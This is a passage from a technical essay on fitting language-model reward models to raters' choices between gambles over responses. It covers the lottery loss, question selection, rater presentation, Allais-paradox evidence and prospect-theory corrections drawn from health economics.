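If she chooses B over the warfarin gamble, the loss is −log σ(r(B) − p × r(A) − (1 − p) × r(C)). An ordinary comparison is the special case where each lottery has only one outcome, so one dataset can contain both kinds of question.

Suppose the current rewards of A, B and C are 4, 2.4 and 0, and the rater chooses B over a gamble that gives A with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 3.6, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of only 0.23, and the loss is 1.46. Training raises r(B) and lowers the other two rewards. The gradient on r(A) is nine times as large as the gradient on r(C) because A is nine times as likely in the gamble. Training on this answer alone could push r(A) below r(B), but ordinary comparisons in the same dataset prevent this.

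Existing code usually scores one chosen and one rejected response. For gambles, each option becomes a list of responses with probabilities, and the core of the code becomes:

```
chosen   = (p_chosen * reward(chosen_responses)).sum()
rejected = (p_rejected * reward(rejected_responses)).sum()
loss     = -logsigmoid(chosen - rejected)
```

A standard gamble requires scores for three responses instead of two. The reinforcement learning stage doesn't change.

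The code has to average the rewards before it applies the logistic function. Drawing one response from the gamble and recording an ordinary comparison with B would instead measure how often a drawn response beats B. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 20, 19 and 0, and the gamble gives a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. The gamble is worth 18, so the model predicts that the rater will choose it over B 27% of the time. A single draw from the gamble would beat B 66% of the time, because the draw is usually A and the percentage hardly depends on how far C's reward falls below B's.

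The same loss works for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the reward of a response y to a prompt x is a multiple of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Here π(y | x) is the response's probability under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the starting model. The constants cancel whenever both options give each prompt the same probability, as they do in gambles within one prompt and in the earlier gamble that mixed the warfarin question with the cover letter.

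If the rater reports an exact indifference point p, the developer could train the reward model with the squared error (r(B) − p × r(A) − (1 − p) × r(C))², but must also set the rewards of A and C or add ordinary comparisons. Otherwise, the model can reduce the error to zero by giving every response the same reward. Whitfill and Slocum also use a squared error, but they fit reward gaps to the amounts that annotators said they would pay, which fix the size of each gap, while an indifference point fixes only the ratio between two gaps.

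Mixing ordinary comparisons with gamble questions can create a conflict. In the earlier example, 90% of raters chose A over B and 99% chose B over C, which put B at 0.68. If the same raters are indifferent between B and the gamble at p = 0.95, no reward function can fit both sets of answers. Indifference means that half of them choose B at that probability, but rewards that fit the ordinary comparisons predict that only 14% would. A joint fit will put B between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on how many questions of each kind the dataset contains.

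*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) relaxes one part of the standard model by letting the sensitivity of people's choices to reward vary according to a learned distribution. It used only ordinary comparisons, and its method would not remove this conflict, because all pairs share the same distribution and a 99% split still implies a larger reward gap than a 90% split. A developer who trusts the gamble answers more than the ordinary comparisons could use the comparisons only to keep responses in order, with a penalty that disappears once the preferred response has the higher reward.

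When several raters answer the same gamble, the share who choose B can serve as a fractional label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) offers a precedent from ordinary comparisons, where it treats graded labels as unbiased estimates of the probability that people prefer one response to the other.

### Choosing the next question

At five questions per response, the total grows quickly. Chajewska and colleagues studied a medical decision about prenatal tests with more than 70 possible outcomes, which would take over 350 bisection questions per patient. They instead chose questions by how much the answers would improve the decision.

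Their method starts with a probability distribution over the patient's utilities, perhaps estimated from earlier patients. The program finds the best strategy given that distribution and estimates the patient's expected loss from following it. If that loss is small enough, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the yes/no gamble question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats. It can ask about a different outcome after each answer, without first finding an indifference point.

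In the earlier choice between policy 1 (always B) and policy 2 (90% A, 10% C), if the developer initially thinks every value of u(B) between 0 and 1 is equally likely, policy 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 and policy 2 has 0.9. A question at p = 0.5, where bisection starts, can't change the decision, because even if the rater chooses B, the average u(B) rises only to 0.75, still below 0.9. At p = 0.9, she has a 10% chance of choosing B. The average u(B) would then be 0.95, and switching to policy 1 would gain 0.05. The value of the question is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

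No other p does better here. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable p for a question about an outcome is always a point where two strategies tie, as the policies do at u(B) = 0.9. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn and Singh study questions that ask people which of several decisions they prefer. The gamble at p = 0.9 is such a question, since its two options are the two policies.

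The calculation changes when raters make mistakes. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives each question a cost and each answer a fixed chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10% and the rater chooses B at p = 0.9, the answer is as likely to be wrong as right, because u(B) was unlikely to be above 0.9 to begin with. The average u(B) rises only to 0.7, so policy 2 is still better. No single answer to this question can change the decision, so a program that plans only one question ahead would never ask it. But three independent answers in favour of B would raise the average to 0.94, enough to switch to policy 1. Boutilier therefore plans sequences of questions, treating the person's utilities as a hidden state and each question as an action that reveals something about it.

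Other methods need less prior knowledge. Wang and Boutilier choose standard gambles that reduce the largest loss the person could suffer under any utility function consistent with the answers so far. Lazzati and Metelli apply the same worst-case standard to reward learning. More recently, *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, presents ways to estimate the value of questions for recommender systems without a probabilistic model of users' preferences.

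For a language model, a developer could train several reward models on the same comparisons and use their disagreement about u(B) as the starting distribution. Limited literature searches in October 2026 found no work that chooses gamble questions about language-model responses this way, and no study that has collected gamble judgments over such responses, though they may have missed some. In 2025, Whitfill and Slocum listed inferring ratings from lottery choices as future work.

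### Showing the gamble to a rater

The closest evidence on presentation therefore comes from other kinds of gambles. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to choose between gambles over life situations described in short texts. The researchers first watched 20 people complete the survey over live video, as a benchmark for the unsupervised answers. Some participants rated the situations before seeing the gambles and others afterwards. Cooper and colleagues expected that rating first would make the gambles easier, but would also encourage people who knew about expected values to calculate an answer. Raters who score A, B and C before choosing might also calculate their answers.

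The most direct wording gives probabilities as percentages, as Robinson and colleagues did. A developer would want to round the awkward ones, such as the 90.625% in the last step of the bisection.

Another wording is "9 users in 10 get response A and 1 gets response C". This may be easier to picture, but it can change the question from one about a single patient's 10% risk of getting dangerous advice to one about a group in which one patient in ten is certain to get it. A rater might accept the risk for herself and still object to a policy that is sure to harm someone. Cooper and colleagues treat attitudes to personal risk and to inequality between people as separate things to measure. If a developer wants the rater's utilities for a single conversation, the wording should describe one user.

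A third option is to show a panel of responses from each of two models and ask which model the rater would prefer to use. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes text generators as lotteries over their outputs and tests a similar format. The researchers gave 90 crowdworkers five story prompts each, with one story per prompt from a human and one from each of four sizes of GPT-3. The workers estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. Their average estimates matched all five results that the researchers expected from earlier work, such as a preference for larger models, while ratings of individual stories on a five-point scale matched only two.

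As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, these percentages don't measure strength of preference, because a worker can be 95% sure that one system is very slightly better. A plain choice between two panels fits the lottery loss more directly. If each panel has m responses, each response has probability 1/m, so a panel's reward is the average reward of its responses.

If the panels cover several prompts, the choice also shows how the rater weighs one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum had experienced labelers compare two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the labelers' stated willingness to pay picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, willingness to pay picked the preferred model 92% of the time and ordinary comparisons 33%. The labelers' overall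 choices contained information about the prompts' relative importance that was missing from their prompt-by-prompt choices.

Small random panels often contain no example of a rare failure. If a model gives dangerous advice 10% of the time, five samples contain no dangerous response 59% of the time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found a related problem with generated images. People who saw one image per system were surprisingly confident about which system was better, perhaps because they didn't imagine how much each system's output could vary. The researchers recommend showing at least four examples. A developer who already knows the failure rate could build the panel to match it, with nine good responses and one dangerous one, but the rater would have much more to read.

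### Real stakes

In laboratory gambles over money, the experimenter can draw the outcome and pay it. Whitfill and Slocum note that an ideal study could collect the money, but their annotators only stated what they would pay. The health gambles above are also hypothetical, because nobody can run a lottery in which painless death is a possible outcome.

Another difficulty is that a gamble over texts gives the rater no real stake in the draw. She has to read A, B and C to judge them, so she has already read the excellent answer whichever one is drawn. Paying her a bonus when the draw is A would create a stake, but her choices would then reflect how much she wants the bonus.

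For harmless tasks, a developer could get around this by describing the outcomes without showing them. For example, a user who needs a cover letter could see excellent, adequate and poor letters written for other people, then choose between an adequate letter for herself and a gamble between an excellent and a poor one. The system would make the draw and give her only that letter, so she would lose time if it were poor. The stakes would be small, because she could edit the letter or ask another chatbot. The gamble has to stay hypothetical when C is seriously harmful, as in the warfarin question, where a real draw would sometimes give a patient dangerous advice.

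## Do people choose between gambles as expected utility theory requires?

A developer who fits a reward model to raters' choices between gambles assumes that the raters follow expected utility. In 1953, Maurice Allais published two problems that many people answer in ways that no utility function allows. Each problem pairs a "sure question", in which one option has a certain outcome, with a "long-shot question", in which both options will probably pay nothing.

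### Two problems that break the independence axiom

The common-consequence problem consists of two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

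Suppose one of 100 tickets decides the prize, in millions of francs:

| Option | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure question, certain option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sure question, gamble | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Long-shot question, safer option | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-shot question, riskier option | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each question, the two options pay the same on 89 of the tickets. On the other 11 tickets, the two questions are identical. The independence axiom therefore requires a person who takes the certain option to take the safer long shot too. With u(0) = 0, the usual pair of choices leads to a contradiction in three lines:

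u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), because she takes the certain option

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500), subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides

0.11 × u(100) < 0.10 × u(500), because she takes the riskier long shot

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a similar problem in 1979 with much smaller prizes. Of their 72 participants, 59 took the certain option in one choice, but only 12 took the safer option when both were unlikely to pay out. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty*, calculate that at most 35% of the participants could have followed expected utility theory.

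Kahneman and Tversky also ran a version of Allais's other problem, the common-ratio problem. The sure question offers 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The long-shot question divides both probabilities by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. According to Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 80% of the subjects chose the certain 3,000 and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them made this pair of choices:

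u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), because she takes the certain option

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000), dividing both sides by four

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000), because she takes the riskier long shot

We can restate both problems as hypothetical choices among the warfarin responses, where A is excellent, B is safe but thin, and C is dangerous. In the common-ratio problem, a rater first chooses between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. She then chooses between a 25% chance of B and a 20% chance of A, with C otherwise in both gambles. If she takes B for certain and then the 20% chance of A, her first choice implies that u(B) is above 0.8 and her second implies that it is below 0.8.

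In the common-consequence problem, she first chooses between B for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of A, an 89% chance of B and a 1% chance of C. She then chooses between an 11% chance of B and a 10% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. If she gives the usual answers, B for certain and then the 10% chance of A, u(B) would have to be both above and below 10/11 (about 0.91).

### How often the violations occur

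Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments on the common-consequence problem from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. In this problem, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and also between two long shots, one riskier than the other. The usual violation of expected utility theory is to choose the sure option and the riskier long shot. The reverse violation is to choose the gamble and the safer long shot. The usual violation was significantly more common than the reverse in 38 experiments and significantly less common in 16. The other 27 showed no systematic pattern.

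Violations are less common when the prizes are small. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller gave the problem to a representative sample of the Dutch population. With hypothetical prizes in the millions, 34% made the usual violation and 16% the reverse. With hypothetical prizes of at most $28, the figures fell to 15% and 6%. Among students in a laboratory facing these low stakes, only 4 of 79 violated expected utility in either direction when the prizes were hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when they were real.

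Changing how the gambles are presented can remove the paradox even when the prizes are large. John Conlisk gave one group the standard problem with prizes in the millions, and 44% made the usual violation while 7% made the reverse one. When another group saw the gambles broken into three steps, 11% made the usual violation and 17% made the reverse. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing the options as simple lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raises the rate of the usual violation by 13.5 percentage points. The violation is also more common when the middle prize is close to the highest one.

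The paradox tends to reverse when the gamble moves probability from the middle prize equally to the highest prize and to winning nothing. Allais's gamble moves 11 percentage points, 10 to the highest prize and 1 to winning nothing. The long-shot question then compares an 11% chance with a 10% chance, and these look so similar that people may choose the larger prize. In an experiment that Pavlo Blavatskyy published in 2013, the gamble moved 25 points to each extreme. The long-shot question became a choice between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the highest, and 44% of the subjects made the reverse violation while only 4% made the usual one.

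Most of these comparisons are between studies that differ in several ways at once. In particular, experimenters rarely pay out large prizes, so it is hard to separate the effect of a prize's size from the effect of its being hypothetical.

The evidence for the common-ratio effect is somewhat stronger. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. It found the usual effect in 85 designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The effect depended most on the number by which the experimenter multiplied the probabilities. Reducing this number from the median of 0.25 to Allais's 0.01 would raise the rate of the usual violation by about 13 percentage points.

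Presentation also had a large influence on these choices. In one experiment in the review, 137 people chose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. When they saw simple probabilities, 54 made the usual violation, choosing the $30 option in the first pair and the $40 option in the second, and 2 did the reverse. When they saw the gambles in frequency form, the numbers were 11 and 5.

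People may also violate the axiom less when they rank or rate gambles instead of choosing between two at a time. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* concludes that the common-ratio effect may be largely an artefact of pairwise choice, although people who ranked the gambles departed from expected utility in other ways. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* reports that the most common pattern of choices across the two questions was the Allais pattern, while the most common pattern of happiness ratings favoured the safer option in both. A developer who switched from choices to ratings might therefore remove the inconsistency but get different estimates of how much people dislike risk.

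### Attraction to certainty or aversion to nothing

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the usual violation to a certainty effect, an extra attraction to options without risk. But in both of Allais's problems, the certain option is the only one that always pays something, so people may choose it to avoid getting nothing. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

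Ninety-six people each made six choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In every choice, both lotteries had the same 89% chance of paying some amount c. The safer lottery had an 11% chance of paying $8, while the riskier one had a 10% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying nothing. The six choices differed only in c, which was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20.

When c is $8, the safer lottery pays $8 for certain, so a person attracted to certainty should choose it in that case and the riskier lottery in the other five. When c is $0, both lotteries will probably pay nothing. A person who wants to avoid getting nothing should choose the safer lottery in the other five cases, where it always pays something, but may choose the riskier one when c is $0.

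Fifty people (52%) made the same choice throughout, as expected utility theory requires. Thirteen (14%) showed the exact pattern expected from aversion to getting nothing, and nobody showed the pattern expected from attraction to certainty. Random choice would produce any given pattern one time in 64. Excluding those 13 people, there was at most weak evidence that the usual violation was more common than the reverse.

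Raising the lowest prize from nothing to $1 also reduced the violations in most of their tests. In a common-ratio problem with real prizes of $30 and $40, 13% of 198 participants made the usual violation and 7% the reverse. When the lowest prize was $1, 11% made each. But in a common-consequence problem with the same participants, 24% still made the usual violation after the change and 16% the reverse. Aversion to getting nothing probably explains some of the violations, but not all of them.

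It's unclear what would count as "nothing" when the outcomes are texts. It might be a refusal or any unhelpful answer. A developer could test this by replacing C with a poor answer that contains one useful sentence and checking whether raters become much more willing to take the gamble.

### How random choice can imitate a violation

People sometimes answer the same question differently when they see it twice, and this randomness can produce the common-ratio pattern even if their underlying preferences follow expected utility.

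Suppose a person's choices follow the logistic formula from the lottery loss, and the certain 3,000 is worth 2 units more to her than the 80% chance of 4,000. She then chooses the certain option 88% of the time. The long-shot question divides both probabilities by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four. The safer option is now only 0.5 units better, so she chooses it 62% of the time.

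If her errors in the two questions are independent, she makes the usual violation with probability 0.88 × 0.38, or 33%, and the reverse violation with probability 0.12 × 0.62, or 7%. A group of people like her would seem to violate expected utility systematically, but only because the smaller difference made the long-shot question harder to answer reliably.

Random choice can produce an apparent reverse effect in the same way. If the gamble were 2 units better than the certain option, the 33% and 7% would be swapped. Experimenters have usually picked prizes for which most people prefer the certain option, so this kind of randomness would usually favour the standard result.

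The conclusion depends on how the randomness arises. The logistic formula adds a random error to the expected utility of each gamble. In the random expected utility model of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2006), a person's utilities for the prizes vary from one occasion to the next, but she applies them without error. If a certain 3,000 is worth more to her at that moment than an 80% chance of 4,000, then a 25% chance of 3,000 is also worth more to her than a 20% chance of 4,000. The proportion of people choosing the safer option should then be the same in both questions, and a fall from 88% to 62% would be evidence against expected utility.

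Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer the random expected utility model. They point out that adding independent errors to the gambles almost always produces preferences that violate expected utility, and can make a person choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. This is a reasonable objection to treating the logistic formula as a version of expected utility theory. But people may still make errors of this kind, and a developer who uses the lottery loss assumes that they do.

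### The dispute over paired valuations

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. In the 3,000/4,000 example, a participant would state the certain sum that is as good to her as an 80% chance of 4,000. She would also state a second sum, such that a 25% chance of it is as good to her as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, both sums have a utility of 0.8 × u(4,000), so they should be equal. If she values certainty for its own sake, the first sum will be smaller than the second.

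McGranaghan and colleagues ran this kind of test online with 900 participants and found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also had the same people make ordinary choices between gambles, and used those choices to demonstrate how noise can produce the effect in people who don't have the preference. Individuals varied substantially, and those whose valuations showed the effect were also more likely to show it in their choices.

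Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations are biased too. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, and the prize is $100. An 80% chance of the prize has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so without error she would value that chance at $64. If an error of 0.5 is equally likely to raise or lower that utility, she says $72.25 or $56.25, an average of $64.25. In the 25%/20% version, dividing by 0.25 makes the same error four times as large, so she says $100 or $36, an average of $68. Comparing the averages would show a common-ratio effect, although her preferences follow expected utility apart from the errors.

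Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the amount of noise differs between the two tasks, almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. Researchers can instead count how many people give a higher valuation in the long-shot version, but the result then depends on how each person's errors in the two tasks are related.

These proofs show that testing for a common-ratio effect with valuations requires assumptions about the noise, but they don't show that a real effect went undetected. In the square-root example, the bias creates a common-ratio effect instead of hiding one. Such bias could explain a null result in the averages only if the errors distorted the guaranteed sums at least as much as the others.

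Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test. They count a common-ratio effect only if most choices go to the certain option in the sure question and most go to the riskier option in the long-shot question. Independent errors can lower a person's rate of choosing the safer option from 88% towards 50% but not below it, so they can't produce the effect by this standard. Of the 143 designs in the common-ratio review, 41% show the effect by this standard and 7% show the reverse. By the weaker standard, which requires only that the safer option lose some support, 79% show the effect.

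The stricter test can still go wrong when it pools people with different tastes. Suppose 60% of a group value the certain option 2 units more than the gamble, and the other 40% value the gamble 10 units more. With logistic errors, 53% of the group choose the certain option in the sure question, but only 40% choose the safer long shot. The majority changes sides even though everyone follows expected utility apart from the errors. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that group data are useful only if people share some preferences. If the errors are symmetric and equally large in both questions, the safer option can lose at most half its support, whatever mixture of people answers. The fall from 80% to 35% in Kahneman and Tversky's data slightly exceeds that limit, though chance might explain the excess in a small sample.

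Expected utility can accommodate most of the 143 results under more flexible assumptions about noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that such assumptions make the theory almost impossible to refute. They simulated people who clearly violate it, then ran a stricter test and a test that allows for flexible noise 10,000 times each. The stricter test detected the violation 9,727 times, and the flexible one detected it 3 times.

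In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the stricter test found the usual effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the low rate to the prizes and probabilities, which covered a much wider range than in earlier studies. They calculated what a hypothetical person who weights probabilities unequally would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. She showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 of them, all with a guaranteed prize between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's average payoff. In the other combinations, one option was so much better that she chose it in both questions.

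This explains why the usual effect would be rare across the wider range, but not why the reverse was equally common, because the hypothetical person never showed the reverse. Both sides' evidence fits a common-ratio effect that occurs in some people and for some gambles but isn't a general feature of how people choose.

In later work, the same team measured both effects over many combinations of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no prominent alternative to expected utility can explain (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*). An earlier Caltech summary of the project reported small but significant common-ratio preferences, and systematic preferences in the reverse direction on common-consequence problems. A developer therefore can't correct for the violations by assuming that everyone has the same extra liking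 for certainty.

### What carries over to annotation

Annotators usually earn a fixed rate and would judge hypothetical gambles. The closest match among these experiments is a group of 153 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues paid them a flat $1.25 to answer Allais's common-consequence problem, plus one extra question, with imaginary prizes in the millions. Of these workers, 49% answered all three questions consistently with expected utility, compared with the 25% that random clicking would produce. Forty workers violated it in the usual direction and 21 in the reverse. Annotators might be more consistent because they know more about the quality of answers than about having millions of dollars, or less consistent because they have to read several long texts before choosing.

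The warfarin gamble has several features that make violations more likely in the money experiments. The stakes are large and hypothetical, many raters would place B close to A, and the most direct wording lists the probabilities. A gamble between versions of a cover letter has much lower stakes, so the experiments with small prizes suggest it would produce fewer violations. However, nobody has shown that the size of a harm from bad advice affects choices in the same way as the size of a cash prize.

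A developer could reduce inconsistencies by describing the gambles as frequencies or in stages, but raters who answer more consistently aren't necessarily reporting their utilities more accurately. The original answers also may not have been mistakes.

A developer could easily measure the problem directly. A rater who is indifferent between B for certain and a 90% chance of A should also be indifferent between a 25% chance of B and a 22.5% chance of A, with C as the other outcome in each gamble. This is a paired valuation in probabilities instead of money. The developer should repeat some questions to see how much of any discrepancy is noise, because converting the second probability to u(B) multiplies any error in it by four.

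These violations are especially likely to affect the standard gamble because its certain option, B, is also the only option that rules out C. Attraction to certainty and aversion to the worst outcome would both raise the estimate of u(B). But a developer choosing between two trained models rarely has a certain option, since both models will sometimes give a dangerous answer. This choice is more like the long-shot question, where many people accept more risk.

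Suppose 80% of raters choose B in the sure question and 65% choose the riskier option in the long-shot question, as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did with money. A reward model fitted with the lottery loss to equal numbers of answers to each question would predict that 75% choose B in the sure question and 57% choose the safer option in the long-shot question. It would get the majority wrong in the long-shot question because the gap in expected reward is four times as large in the sure question, so answers to the sure question influence the fit more.

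## How far do probability weighting and loss aversion distort the measured utilities?

If raters choose B partly because it is certain, their answers put u(B) too high, and a developer who wants to correct this needs to know by how much. The usual source of numbers is cumulative prospect theory, which *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) proposed as a description of how people choose, not how they should. Unlike expected utility theory, it holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have, and that they multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability.

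### The value function and the weighting functions

For an amount of money x, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The exponent makes each further dollar of gain or loss matter slightly less. The factor 2.25, usually written λ, measures loss aversion, so a loss of $100 counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100.

The weighting functions turn a stated probability p into a decision weight:

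w+(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains

w−(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69) for losses

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |

Raising the chance of a prize from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05 to its weight, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.29. The weight of a certain option includes all of that 0.29.

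A gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss is worth w+ times the value of the gain plus w− times the (negative) value of the loss. The weights w+ and w− needn't add up to one. Gambles with more outcomes require a more complicated rule based on cumulative probabilities, but a standard gamble has only two outcomes.

The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. Their answers were noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between the values they gave the same gambles in different sessions. Tversky and Kahneman call the weighting formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 1% row of the table is less reliable than the others.

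### One indifference point, several utilities

Suppose a rater is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, expected utility gives u(B) = 0.90.

The simplest correction is for probability weighting alone. If the rater thinks of C as the starting point, A and B are both gains, so loss aversion has no effect. The gamble is then worth w+(0.9) × 1, so u(B) is about 0.71.

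But a rater who is offered B for certain may come to see B as the reference point, as Hershey and Schoemaker suspected. A is then a gain of 1 − u(B), C is a loss of u(B), and B itself counts as zero. Since she is indifferent, the gamble must also be worth zero:

w+(p) × (1 − u(B)) − λ × w−(1 − p) × u(B) = 0

Solving for u(B) gives

u(B) = w+(p) / (w+(p) + λ × w−(1 − p))

With p = 0.9 and λ = 2.25, this is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65. The formula omits the exponent 0.88 because that exponent describes how people value amounts of money. Responses aren't amounts of money, so the formula uses gains and losses in utility directly.

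Loss aversion and probability weighting contribute about equally here. With λ = 2.25 and undistorted probabilities, the formula gives 0.80. With probability weighting and no loss aversion (λ = 1), it gives 0.81. The 0.81 is higher than the earlier 0.71 because C now has its own weight of 0.17 instead of the 0.29 left over after weighting A.

The size of the correction depends on the indifference point. An indifference point of 50% becomes 0.29 and one of 99% becomes 0.91, while one of 10% hardly changes.

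Such differences could reverse what a model learns. In the earlier example, where the model's detailed answers had an average utility of 0.8, training would favour the cautious answer if u(B) were 0.90 and the detailed style if it were 0.65. A developer should therefore want good evidence for the correction before applying it.

### Standard gambles and time trade-offs in health economics

Most of that evidence comes from health economics, where researchers use standard gambles to value states of health. They put death at 0 and full health at 1, then multiply the value of a state by the years a person spends in it. This gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health agencies use to compare treatments.

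The time trade-off method uses the same scale but involves no probabilities. A respondent might say that 14 years in full health are as good as 20 years with an illness, which gives life with the illness a value of 14/20, or 0.7. The calculation assumes that every year of life counts equally.

In principle, the standard gamble and the time trade-off should give the same values, but the standard gamble usually gives higher ones. In 2002, the health economist Han Bleichrodt proposed that prospect theory could explain the gap. Loss aversion would raise the values from both methods, probability weighting would affect only the standard gamble, and a tendency to value some future years more than others would affect only the time trade-off.

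The formula for u(B) comes from an earlier paper by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001). *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* proposed correcting people's answers with average parameters from earlier research when an analyst can't resolve their inconsistencies with them. In the paper's experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between probability equivalents and certainty equivalents. Both methods use gambles, so the time trade-off is a more independent comparison.

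Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, made that comparison and measured the distortions separately for each person. They recruited 99 business students in Rotterdam and excluded two who refused to give up any years of life. The students imagined becoming ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states by both methods. They also chose between gambles over gained or lost years of life. Lipman et al. used these choices to measure each student's loss aversion, decision weights at five probabilities, and utility for extra or lost years.

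The median λ was 2, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. About 72% of the students were loss averse, 15% were neutral and 13% gave gains more weight than losses. The average values before and after correction were:

| Health state | Time trade-off, raw | Standard gamble, raw | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
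| Worst | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Before correction, the standard gamble utilities were higher by 0.09 to 0.13, and all three differences were statistically significant. After correction, the differences were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and none was significant. For the mildest state, correcting for loss aversion alone lowered the standard gamble utility from 0.75 to 0.63, and correcting for probability weighting alone lowered it to 0.64.

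The result depended on how Lipman and colleagues represented the weights. The table uses each student's measured weights at five probabilities, joined by straight lines. When they fitted Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter curve to each student's data, significant gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained, and the standard gamble value of the mildest state was 0.60 instead of 0.51. Developers would probably prefer a smooth curve with few parameters, but it may leave similar gaps in their data.

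The task also appeared to be hard. Twenty-nine of the 97 students gave a health state a lower value than another state that was worse in at least one respect and better in none. Excluding these students did not change the main results.

### What agreement between the methods can't show

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, which is a serious possibility with loss aversion because the correction for it has the same algebraic form in both.

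Suppose someone says that a fraction t of her remaining years, spent in full health, is as good as all of them spent in an illness with value h. If she takes the illness as her reference point, she gains 1 − h in quality for a fraction t of the time, and loses a fraction 1 − t of her years at quality h. If every year counts equally, indifference means

t × (1 − h) = λ × (1 − t) × h, so h = t / (t + λ × (1 − t))

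This is the standard gamble formula with t in place of p and no probability weighting. If both methods gave a raw value of 0.65, they would still agree after correction for any λ, at 0.65 with λ = 1, 0.48 with λ = 2 and 0.38 with λ = 3. Agreement between the methods is therefore almost no evidence that λ is right, although λ has a large effect on the corrected value.

The data fit this analysis, supporting the correction for probability weighting more strongly than the correction for loss aversion. When Lipman and colleagues corrected both the standard gamble and the time trade-off for loss aversion alone, their utilities still differed by 0.09 to 0.11. Correcting the standard gamble for probability weighting alone brought it within about 0.02 of the uncorrected time trade-off for the two milder states.

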